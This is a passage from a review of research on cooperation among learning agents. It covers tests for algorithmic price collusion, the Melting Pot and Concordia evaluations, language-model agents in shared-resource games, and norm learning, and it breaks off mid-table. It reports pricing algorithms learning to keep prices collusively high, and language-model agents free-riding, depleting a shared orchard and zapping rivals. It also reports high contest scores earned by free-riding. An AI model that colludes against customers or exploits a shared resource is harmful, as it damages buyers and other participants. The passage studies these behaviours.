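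Other researchers also conclude that high prices do not need a threat. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence*, attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than to very sophisticated algorithms. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers whose algorithms ignore competitors' prices. When the sellers' price experiments gave a clear enough signal, long-run prices rose above the competitive level and could reach the joint monopoly outcome.

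### The reply about exploration

In 2023, before Lambin's paper, Calvano and colleagues responded to a similar finding by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose algorithms charged high prices even without memory or concern for the future. They agreed that those prices were spurious and blamed the inflated starting estimates described earlier. An agent that relies on inflated estimates to explore may give up on a good price too early. If it tries undercutting when its rival also happens to charge a low price, it earns little. Its estimate for that price then falls below its estimate for some other price, and it has no reason to try undercutting again. An agent that explores at random will try it again anyway. In the 2023 simulations, buyers bought from the cheaper seller, unit costs were 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Randomly exploring agents without memory almost always ended up at about 1.07,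 the lowest available price above cost.

Calvano and colleagues repeated the forced price cut in this market. Agents that explored at random and cared about the future punished it. Agents that had reached high prices through inflated estimates did not punish it if they had no memory or gave the future almost no weight. The test can therefore give a negative result even when prices are high.

Banchio and Mantegazza analysed agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Such agents should learn to defect, but they can get stuck alternating between cooperation and defection. An agent revises its estimate of only one action's value at a time, and the estimate for defecting changes faster than the one for cooperating, so the two can stay almost level. More random exploration removes the effect.

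Den Boer and colleagues' own figures support the point about exploration. In their two-price market, the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium with punishment was 1% when each agent made about 100 random choices in all, 16% with about 1,000 and 46% with about 10,000, before levelling off at around 55%. They also calculated that win-stay, lose-shift can be such an equilibrium only once the rival chooses at random no more than about 29% of the time, because a more erratic rival cannot be relied on to reward restraint. Almost no pairs played it before exploration fell below that level, and the number began to rise soon afterwards. This timing suggests that incentives played a part in what the agents learned.

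Lambin nevertheless argues that the 2020 experiment also produces prices above the competitive level when the agents have no memory, and that this refutes the claim of genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues had also reported a small gain without memory. The refutation works only if prices without memory are nearly as high as those with it. If they are only slightly above the competitive level, memory would still account for most of the original gain.

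Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms from the 2020 experiment punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, because some textbook strategies do the same, but they admit that it is puzzling. A seller has no need to deter its competitor from charging more. The finding suggests that the algorithms learned to react to any departure from a familiar pair of prices, and that this habit happens to make undercutting unprofitable.

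The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different runs of the same training process. Some trained pairs seem to deter undercutting, while others are simply stuck, and forcing one agent to cut its price for one period does not always show which kind a pair is.

### Retraining one agent against the others

Courthoud proposed a more demanding test. After both agents finish training, the experimenter freezes one and resets the other's exploration to its starting level so that it can learn a new strategy. The retrained agent acts like an invading mutant, except that it has to search for its strategy. This removes the main weakness of the forced cut, which is that it tests only deviations the experimenter thought of. It also breaks the habit that protected the blind agents, because an agent exploring heavily will often try a low price several times in a row.

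The blind agents failed this test, because the retrained agent learned to exploit its partner and earned more than before. The same happened with agents that could see each other's prices, although the new strategy had to be more complicated because a simple undercut would have provoked a response. As a check, Courthoud retrained an agent against one that always charged the competitive price, and the retrained agent found no better strategy than charging that price too.

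If the retrained agent earns more, its old strategy was not a best response, because the experimenter now has a better one in hand. This conclusion does not depend on how the agent found the new strategy. It does depend on a fair comparison, with the same frozen partner, the same discounting of future profits and enough sessions to exclude luck. And it applies only to the partner as it was when training stopped. A partner that was still learning might have responded to the exploitation and ended it. (If a frozen partner still adapts within each game, the new agent may even learn to steer that adaptation to its own advantage.)

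Failure to earn more is weaker evidence, because the agent may have searched badly. Freezing the partner makes the search easier, since the agent's surroundings no longer change and the guarantee for single learners can apply again. But the agent may stop exploring too soon, or may be unable to represent the strategy it needs. Tit-for-two-tats illustrates the second problem. It can be exploited by a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting, but an agent that saw only its partner's last move, and always responded to the same move in the same way, could not alternate against it. The agent would settle for full cooperation, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that tit-for-two-tats was safe.

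Results so far differ on how much there is to exploit. If the table is small enough, the experimenter can calculate the best response exactly, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. In their study, the best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average, whereas Calvano and colleagues put the average shortfall at 0.2%. A retrained rival also made clear gains against Courthoud's agents, which chose from five prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found that some Q-learning agents kept colluding even when their partner played the best response against them. Agents trained with UCB, another common method, colluded with their training partners but were often exploitable. Exploitability therefore has to be measured for each trained group, and it also depends on the payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift resists exploitation in den Boer and colleagues' market but not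 in the prisoner's dilemma that Luo and colleagues use as an illustration.

Courthoud presents retraining as a way to detect collusion because colluding agents, unlike competitive ones, can be exploited. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' definition, under which high prices are genuinely collusive only if undercutting does not pay. In a long donation game, for instance, a retrained agent could gain by defecting against a frozen partner that always cooperates, but could not improve on its earlier payoff against a frozen tit-for-tat player or a permanent defector. Retraining therefore identifies the unconditional cooperator but does not distinguish tit-for-tat from permanent defection, so a regulator who relied on it would detect fragile cartels but miss stable ones.

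It would also be impractical, as Courthoud acknowledges, because retraining costs a firm money while its algorithm experiments, and every competitor's algorithm would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried to retrain an agent on one firm's past records, which show how rivals responded when the firm experimented with unusual prices. The retrained agents chose more competitive prices if the original pair had been colluding. In the market where agents could see each other's prices, however, their profits were not significantly higher, perhaps because they had fitted their strategy too closely to a small amount of data.

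### Pairing agents that trained apart

A third test keeps each agent's strategy fixed but changes its partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when agents were paired with partners from other training runs. Luo and colleagues found that two such agents can earn less than they would at competitive prices. Den Boer and colleagues cite a similar result by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, in which collusion broke down once the algorithms were moved out of their training environment.

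Agents that had genuinely learned to punish undercutting could fail in the same way, so this failure doesn't prove that the original cooperation was spurious. In the 2020 experiment, the price both agents settled on ranged from 1.62 to 1.97 across runs, and agents tended to punish any move away from their own pair's prices. Suppose an agent used to 1.78 meets one used to 1.85. Each sees a price that its training partner would not have charged and responds as it would to cheating, even though both might have deterred undercutting well in their original pairs.

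If the agents can keep learning, cooperation may return. Luo and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that collusion fades after rematching but can re-emerge after roughly 40,000 rounds. If each round lasted 15 minutes, the interval they give for price updates by Amazon sellers, this would take about 14 months. That is a long wait for a firm, but the original training, for which they cite 1.5 million rounds, would take more than 40 years.

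Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether firms would choose algorithms that collude if they had only about three months, or 10,000 rounds, to profit from them. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the 1,000 agents into types. Some had colluded with their training partner but were exploitable, some had colluded and were robust against a best response, and some had hardly colluded. Each firm chose a type and how fast its agent would keep learning. The researchers then played the agents against each other, never pairing two from the same training run, and looked for Nash equilibria in the firms' choices.

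When both firms had the same costs, Luo and colleagues found collusive equilibria. In one, both firms chose exploitable colluders and let them learn quickly, earning about 70% of the full gain from collusion. In another, firms mixed exploitable and robust colluders and earned around 50%. Agents playing their original training partners earned more than 80% with little or no further learning. Much of the cooperation survived the change of partner, but only because the agents kept adapting. When firms could choose agents that started with lower estimates of future profit, the equilibrium moved to robust agents and collusion declined.

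Unequal costs weakened collusion more. When one firm had a unit cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the lower-cost firm did best with agents that had hardly colluded in training, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 even when one seller's costs were twice the other's. But their two agents trained together with identical settings, and neither firm could choose a different kind of algorithm. The high prices in that experiment may therefore be weak evidence of what happens when firms choose their software independently.

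The same study includes a much shorter test with language models, which played 50 rounds after reading the record of earlier games. Models whose record showed more collusion tended to keep prices high, or to return to high prices after a partner had exploited them.

Trained agents can also be rematched with people. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) trained Q-learning agents in a simple market where 60 simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller, then froze the agents and had people compete against them. The most successful agents had learned win-stay, lose-shift. Markets with two algorithms were more collusive than markets with two people, but when one algorithm faced one person, prices were about the same as between two people. With three sellers, replacing one of three people with an algorithm made the market more competitive. The algorithms' advantage with each other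 thus largely disappeared when their partners did not share their strategy.

### What each test can rule out

The three tests give different results for different kinds of trained pairs. The table assumes that the agents are frozen, that a retrained agent finds the best response, and that each agent's new partner is of the same kind but from another training run.

| How the agents behave | One-period price cut | Retrained agent | Prices after rematching |
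|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge a high price | pays | earns more | stay high |
| See only their own prices and punish themselves | does not pay | earns more | stay high |
| Deter all undercutting, with the same target price in every run | does not pay | earns no more | stay high |
| Deter all undercutting, with a different target price in each run | does not pay | earns no more | may collapse |
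| Always charge the competitive price | does not pay | earns no more | stay low |

A forced price cut that loses money rules out the simplest failure, in which an agent overlooked a profitable brief undercut. It does not rule out self-punishment, which only retraining exposes. Retraining cannot distinguish deterrence from ordinary competition, but the experimenter can do so by looking at the prices. Rematching can rule out dependence on a particular partner, but agents that charge a high price whatever others do will always pass it. An experimenter who used only rematching would therefore prefer the most exploitable pair in the table to a pair that deters all undercutting but settled on its own target price.

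## Does cooperation carry over to unfamiliar partners?

Agents that train together practice only in the situations they create for one another. If they settle into cooperation early, they rarely meet a defector again, so training does little to shape their response to one. They may also rely on conventions that nobody outside the group shares, as the rematched pricing agents did. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers can mistake this growing dependence on familiar partners for progress.

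Researchers guard against the mistake by testing agents with held-out co-players, which the agents never met in training. They can then record how an agent treats different strangers, or how much it earns among them. Most large evaluations record earnings, but an agent can earn a lot among strangers without cooperating.

### Judging a stranger by its record

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, recorded how agents treated strangers. In each round of a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, two of three agents were picked at random to play while the third watched. Learners that care only about their own reward usually end up defecting in this game, so Baker changed the training. In each episode, the agents received random shares of one another's rewards, and each had only a noisy indication of who was sharing with whom. An agent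 that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's actions. For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so each agent played only for itself.

In the hold-out test, Baker replaced one agent with a program that either always cooperated or always defected. The agent being tested did not play until the last round, so it had only watched the program play the third agent. The trained agents defected against the defector far more often than against the cooperator. Agents trained without reward sharing never learned to tell the two apart, and neither did agents that had known exactly who was sharing rewards with whom.

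ALLC, which always cooperates, and ALLD, which always defects, would both fail this test because each treats every stranger alike. An agent that cooperated only with its training partners would fail too. But a program that never varies its move is the easiest kind of stranger to recognise, so passing is weak evidence of how an agent would handle one that is harder to recognise.

Baker's second test was harder. The agent under test first played a few rounds with another trained agent, and then that partner played against an agent that always defected. When the agent under test faced both, it should have cooperated with its earlier partner and defected against the defector. In some runs it cooperated up to 60% more with the partner than with the defector, but Baker describes the result as far from perfect. Agents did much better when they had often trained against older versions of one another,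 which gave them more varied partners.

### Residents and visitors in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to test agents with strangers on a much larger scale. Melting Pot is a collection of small simulated worlds. Each world, with its map, objects and physical rules, is called a "substrate", and researchers may train their agents in it for as long as they like. In the test, these agents, the "focal population", play alongside a "background population" they have never met. A substrate combined with a background population is called a "scenario". The second version of Melting Pot has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios.

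Focal agents cannot train during a scenario, although they can respond to what has happened in it so far. Their score is their own average reward:

score = (total reward of all focal agents) ÷ (number of focal agents)

In "resident" scenarios, a few unfamiliar players join a majority of focal agents. Leibo and colleagues use these scenarios to check whether the group keeps cooperating. This resembles an invasion test, except that the score excludes the unfamiliar players' rewards.

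The omission can matter a great deal. Suppose ten players all play the donation game with one another every round, with b = 3 and c = 1, and one is a visiting permanent defector. If the other nine are ALLC players, each earns 15 a round, which is 2 from each of eight fellow residents minus the 1 it gives to the visitor. If they are TFT players, each earns 16 a round after the first. The two groups look almost equally robust by these scores, but after the first round the visitor earns 27 a round among the ALLC players and nothing among the TFT players, so it would spread in the first group and die out in the second. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' reward, but only as a secondary measure.

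In "visitor" scenarios, the focal agents are the minority. These scenarios can show whether an agent picks up an established group's conventions by observation, though NormGym tests this more directly. Leibo and colleagues also included "universalization" scenarios, which have no strangers. The experimenter fills every place with copies of one focal agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

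Melting Pot is designed to penalise groups that depend on a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents have trained together and settled into three cleaners and four harvesters. The experimenter draws focal agents at random and may draw the same one more than once, so a team of three will contain no cleaner about 19% of the time. A group copes only if its members can switch to a job when they see that nobody else is doing it.

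Leibo and colleagues also found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. A likely explanation, based on Baker's reasoning, is that agents that met only cooperation in training had no chance to learn how to respond to a defector. One possible remedy is to train agents with a wide variety of partners, as Weis and colleagues did.

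### How free-riding earns a high score

Clean Up, one of Melting Pot's substrates, is a sequential social dilemma, a game in which cooperating requires a series of actions instead of a single move. Players earn reward by harvesting fruit, which grows poorly if a nearby river gets too dirty. Anyone can clean the river, but a player who is cleaning isn't harvesting, and the fruit goes to whoever reaches it first.

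In one Clean Up scenario, three focal agents join four altruists, who clean the river for everybody. Any cleaning by the focal agents is unnecessary and lowers their average score. Suppose the altruists clean enough for each harvester to collect 20 pieces of fruit. If all three focal agents harvest, their average score is 20. If one of them cleans instead, it falls to about 13, and if all three clean, it is zero.

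Three agents that never clean would therefore get the highest possible score, and so would three agents that clean whenever the river needs it but have seen that it doesn't. To tell the two groups apart, an experimenter has to test them with different partners. In another Clean Up scenario, the focal agents are the majority and the visitors free-ride. Agents that never clean do badly there because the river stays dirty, and they would also do badly in a universalization scenario.

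An average over many scenarios depends on how many of each type the designers included. With the same donation-game payoffs, a visiting permanent defector averages 3 a round with ALLC hosts and 0 with TFT hosts, while a visiting TFT player averages 2 with either. If an evaluation averaged over visits like these, the defector would outscore the TFT player whenever scenarios with ALLC hosts outnumbered those with TFT hosts by more than two to one.

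### What the contest winners were good at

Results from the Melting Pot contest suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final entries were tested in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The organisers reported that the winning entry used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results to find out what the high-scoring entries were good at.

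The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to demand, using 16 labels. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only labels that went with lower scores, since a demand ought to make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor, and "prosocial newcomers". For each entry they estimated an ability θ for each demand, and a "base chance" ρ that stands in wherever a demand is absent. The model multiplies seven factors to predict a score between 0 and 1:

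predicted score = product over the seven demands of (θ if the scenario makes that demand, ρ if it doesn't)

Two entries show how this can separate ability from overall success. The base chance was 0.837 for an entry from Team 1 and 0.806 for one from Team 4, and their reciprocity estimates were 0.416 and 0.834. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts 0.29 for Team 1's entry and 0.22 for Team 4's. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, Team 4's entry is higher, at 0.23 compared with 0.14 for Team 1's.

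Across the contest, high-scoring entries tended to have a high base chance. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. Some entries with a high base chance had learned their behaviour, so the pattern isn't limited to the hard-coded winner.

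The profiles are good evidence that the contest score mixed cooperation with other kinds of competence. They are weaker evidence about how cooperative any entry was, because Tešić and colleagues inferred the abilities from the same focal rewards. For example, Team 1's entries had estimates close to 1 for being a visitor, but a visitor can get high rewards by free-riding on altruists. The labels "teaching" and "sanctioning" also applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the profiles cannot show which of them an entry was good at. And because the model did not account for differences between substrates, an entry that happened to do badly in one substrate could appear to lack whichever ability its scenarios required.

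### The Concordia contest

In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) adapted Melting Pot's design to agents built on language models. They tried to prevent agents from doing well by free-riding, so they chose situations in which an agent does well only if it finds gains it can share with others. In Concordia, the software they used, agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "Game Master" decides what happens.

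The contest, held in 2024, attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which determined things such as what the agent remembered and how it prompted the model.

Smith and colleagues built the scenarios from five situations:

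- Contestants on a reality show play short social dilemmas and can talk before they choose.
- Friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios. The tested agent's strategy was in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores in each scenario so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 the highest. They ranked the agents with Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the leading agents then played one another to decide the winner.

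The average score was 0.426, which left a lot of room for improvement. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents outperformed the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. With only 14 scenarios, though, it is hard to separate the effect of one demand from whatever else the scenarios with that demand had in common.

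Smith and colleagues also used a language model to compare each agent's behavior with the strategy in its code. Agents got distracted from the task, made selfish decisions or lost track of their goals. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer, so some low scores may reflect poor language skills rather than a lack of cooperation. Little can therefore be inferred from the scores about today's much stronger models. The participants' experience remains more relevant. Several reported that their agents had scored much higher in the scenarios available during development. The teams may have fitted their agents to those scenarios even though they knew the final test would use different ones.

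### Hidden rules and mixed teams

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent language models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Five agents shared each world, and each agent's score depended only on the apples it ate. Agents could watch others nearby but could not communicate, and they had to work out each world's hidden rules for themselves.

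In OpenCleanup, based on Clean Up, agents pick up two base tools in a particular order to make a cleaning tool. Seven of the 16 possible orders work, and each makes a tool that does a different job. In OpenHarvest, agents eat apples from shared trees. An empty spot grows a new apple only while there are other apples nearby, so a patch stays bare once agents have eaten all its apples. Apples come in several colours and stages of ripeness, and hidden rules determine how much each is worth and how fast it grows back.

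Each hidden rule set stayed the same for five trials of up to 400 steps. The map reset before each trial, but the agents kept a record of what they had discovered and a short list of lessons they had written, so they could adapt to the world and to one another without any change to the model's weights. Guo and colleagues ran each same-model team on only three seeds per environment, each with one map and one rule set, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

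To confirm that both worlds were social dilemmas, Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams, which they trace to a 1973 article by Thomas Schelling. A Schelling diagram plots what a cooperator earns, C(x), and what a defector earns, D(x), when x of the other players cooperate. If five players each play the donation game with the other four, using b = 3 and c = 1, then C(x) = 3x − 4 and D(x) = 3x. A player always earns 4 more by defecting, but each player earns 8 if all five cooperate and nothing if all five defect. The donation game therefore has both "greed", the temptation to defect when many others cooperate, and "fear", the reason to defect when few do.

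Guo and colleagues measured the curves by instructing some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, an agent got more reward by defecting no matter how many others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, agents had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, since a lone cooperator among four defectors got more reward than a defector did when nobody cooperated. This is because apples grow only if somebody cleans.

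#### Teams of one model

In OpenCleanup, most teams earned more in the second trial, once they knew some of the working tools. Fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the work. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5.

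A low number can mean that agents are free-riding or that they have divided the work sensibly. The total amount of cleaning helps to distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and maintained their earnings, which suggests that they had divided the work. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials.

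The agents' notes show how the decline could begin. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without cleaning, and wrote that going to the orchard had worked well. Another agent in the same trial cleared 49 cells of the river and ate nothing. Each agent saw only its own score, so the harvester could credit its high score to harvesting and overlook the cleaner's contribution.

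No team kept the orchard in OpenHarvest alive for a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other models. Knowing the rules did not explain the gap. By the last trial, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each knew 76% of the apple values, but the DeepSeek agents earned only 8.9 points. Even the Claude agents showed less restraint after the second trial. Almost all of them concluded that their teammates would eat whatever they left, although those teammates were copies of the same model.

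#### One cooperator among strangers

Guo and colleagues then put one agent from each of five models in the same world, leaving out GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-4B. They used the same three seeds as before, so each environment's result comes from only three groups.

In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any same-model team except Claude's. Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good to its own disadvantage.

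That conclusion is a little too strong. In one run, Claude's notes after the third trial recorded three of the other four agents treating waste, so Claude was doing the most work but was not working alone. Guo and colleagues also ran no mixed team without Claude, which would have shown how much difference Claude made. Claude may also have persisted for reasons other than generosity. The Schelling diagram for OpenCleanup suggests that when nobody else will clean the river, an agent that wants apples does better to clean it itself.

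In OpenHarvest, Claude's advantage disappeared. The mixed team stripped the orchard about as quickly as the other models' own teams had, and Claude earned no more than the rest. Claude explained in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others." It still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. In one run it tried to drive off the worst offender with a beam that sends a player back to its starting point, and noted that one or two hits had not worked.

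Guo and colleagues infer that one restrained agent cannot protect a shared resource from four that deplete it. This is probably true of OpenHarvest, where the other four agents can take whatever one leaves on a tree. But Claude gave up its restraint, so five agents were depleting the orchard for much of the experiment. Claude had cooperated for longer with copies of itself, and this cooperation did not carry over to partners that took whatever Claude left.

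## Can a newcomer learn a group's cooperative norm?

When Claude joined four strangers in OpenHarvest, the group had no shared rule about leaving apples to regrow, so Claude could learn only that restraint did not benefit it. Many groups do have such rules and punish members who break them. A newcomer has to learn these rules, often without anyone explaining them.

### Inferring, complying and enforcing

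To take up a norm, a newcomer must be able to work out what the norm is, follow it, and help enforce it. Suppose a village shares a lake and forbids fishing on Sundays. A newcomer could know the rule and fish on Sundays anyway. It could comply without knowing the rule, by copying its neighbours or because it happens to work elsewhere on Sundays. It could also enforce the rule without following it, by reporting others who fish on Sundays while secretly doing so itself.

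A newcomer that complies with the norm but never enforces it can weaken a group without anyone noticing. Such newcomers leave the group open to defectors, as players that always cooperate (ALLC) do when they spread among tit-for-tat players. Experiments on norm learning cover different combinations of the three abilities, so success in one may not carry over to another.

### Learning from public sanctions

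The most direct evidence of a norm is what happens to someone who breaks it. Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish another agent. Agents punish each other by zapping them with a beam. Whenever one agent comes close enough to zap another, the whole group learns whether it did and what it saw at the time. Each of these events becomes a training example, even if the agent didn't zap.

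The classifier outputs a probability of disapproval, and training reduces its average error. The error for one event is −ln(the probability the classifier gave to what happened). If it gives disapproval a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11 when the zap comes and 2.30 when it doesn't, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Predicting disapproval well doesn't by itself make an agent enforce anything, so Vinitsky and colleagues added a bonus for zapping when the classifier's estimated chance of disapproval is at least 50%, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for any other zap. They added no reward for compliance. Agents learn to comply to avoid being zapped. One zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark, and another zap while the mark lasts removes the agent for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

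In one of the two test worlds, agents can plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can see who has been free-riding. Groups with the classifier and the bonus came closer to planting a single colour, and earned more, than groups without them. The number of zaps did not noticeably change, so the gain must have come from how the agents used their zaps.

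Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished free-riders, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the sanctions then kept agents planting it. A newcomer that learned this norm would help enforce an arrangement that every member liked less than some alternative.

All the agents in these experiments began learning together and formed their norms as a group, so the results don't show whether a newcomer could learn an existing norm. But one result suggests why that might be difficult. In the other test world, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell when Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning throughout training. One explanation they offer is forgetting. Once nobody breaks a rule, nobody is punished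 for breaking it, and the classifier stops recognizing what the group disapproved of. A newcomer to a group that never broke its rules would have the same problem from the start, because it would see no sanctions.

### Inferring rules from conduct

A newcomer can learn a group's norms from what its members choose not to do, even if no one ever breaks those norms. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) learn this way. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms, so if another agent passes up something it wants, a norm may be the reason.

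The agents update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. For two candidate norms, the rule says to multiply the odds between them by how much more likely the observed behaviour is under one than under the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour under norm T ÷ chance under norm L)

Suppose a newcomer to an orchard knows that the group has exactly one of two norms. Norm T forbids picking apples in another agent's territory, and norm L forbids picking the last apple in a patch. At first, the newcomer thinks the two norms are equally likely. The chances in the table are invented for illustration.

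| What the newcomer sees | Chance under T | Chance under L | Probability of T afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent walks past a full patch in another's territory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| A different agent does the same | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% |
| An agent leaves the last apple in another's territory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| An agent picks from a full patch in another's territory | 0.1 | 0.7 | 56% |
| A bystander punishes the picker | 0.8 | 0.05 | 95% |

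The newcomer learns nothing from the last apple, because both norms forbid taking it. The theft cancels most of the earlier evidence, since it could mean either that T is not the norm or that somebody broke it. The punishment settles the question because it multiplies the odds by 16, while each act of restraint multiplies them by only 3.

Oldenburg and Tan's agents do not use sanctions, so they would stop before the last row. They also face a harder problem than choosing between two norms, because any combination of 68 candidates could be in force. To keep the calculation manageable, an agent updates its belief in each candidate separately, as though that were the only norm. It estimates how valuable each action would be to another agent if the norm held, and assumes that the other agent is more likely to take actions with higher value.

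In the main test, a learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. These were two prohibitions, including one against picking apples in foreign territory, and three obligations, including one that required "cleaner" agents to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. After 300 steps, the learner had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, where accepting a norm meant giving it a probability of at least 95%. Earlier trial-and-error learning methods had needed millions of steps.

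However, only 32% of the norms the learner accepted were real. These averages imply that it believed in about four real rules and nine imaginary ones. Some of the imaginary rules came from regularities nobody intended. For example, the cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move while pollution was high and concluded that moving was forbidden when it exceeded 55%. The learner also tended to reject a real rule, that a farmer must pay the cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and often failed.

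A newcomer that believes in many rules the group doesn't have may never break a real one, so a test that counted only violations would give it a perfect score, even though it may avoid useful actions for no reason. The experiment also doesn't show that newcomers will choose to comply, because Oldenburg and Tan built in a penalty for breaking any norm an agent believed in. An agent whose only goal was to collect apples could learn the same rules and break them whenever that got it more apples.

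### Whether norms persist among learners

A norm lasts only if newcomers learn it well enough to teach the next ones. Oldenburg and Tan tested this with six agents, two in each of three roles. Three of the agents knew the norms at the start. Each agent lived for a fixed number of steps, then a newcomer that knew none of the norms took over its role. The simulations ran for three cycles of generations.

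A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but all the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. A new agent could learn a prohibition from five others because it applied to everyone, but each obligation applied to a single role, which only one other agent had. The agents were also uncertain about the norms, so they picked a set to follow at random, in proportion to their beliefs, and picked again every ten steps. An agent could therefore abandon an obligation halfway through, which left the others with less evidence that the obligation existed.

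The group lost some of its most valuable norms in this way. In a separate comparison, the duty to clean the river raised the agents' rewards much more than prohibitions on picking apples where few were left. Cooperation that requires work may be harder to pass on than cooperation that requires only restraint, because a newcomer can see restraint all the time but sees the work only when it is somebody's turn. However, this result comes from one simulation with one way of sampling norms, and Oldenburg and Tan attribute the loss partly to the sampling.

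In another experiment, groups of three agents started with no norms at all. The agents tried out rules they half believed in, took one another's behaviour as evidence, and converged on shared norms without any punishment. Many of these norms did nothing useful.

### NormGym

Oldenburg and Tan gave their learner a list of possible norms. In NormGym, Li and colleagues gave language models no such list, so a model has to think of the rule as well as test it. The 50 norms fall into four families:

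- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding one of the exits.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when an agent acts, for example by requiring it to visit a certain area before sitting down.
- Coordination norms (16) prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or an L.
- Allocation norms (11) govern shared resources, for example by reserving certain seats for agents with a particular shirt colour.

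The newcomer learns for 200 steps alongside five to nine other agents, at least one of which breaks the norm during that time. At every step, the newcomer records what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It can consult the last ten steps and a permanent record of the violations it has seen. It then carries its final belief into the tests, half of which use the layout where it learned and half of which use new ones.

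Each test sets two goals, such as ordering at a counter and then leaving. The newcomer achieves "joint success" only if it reaches both goals without violating the norm. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, which means an agent that heads straight for its goals can't comply by luck. The table gives joint success in per cent, and the results by family come from the familiar layout.

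| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, familiar layout | All norms, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
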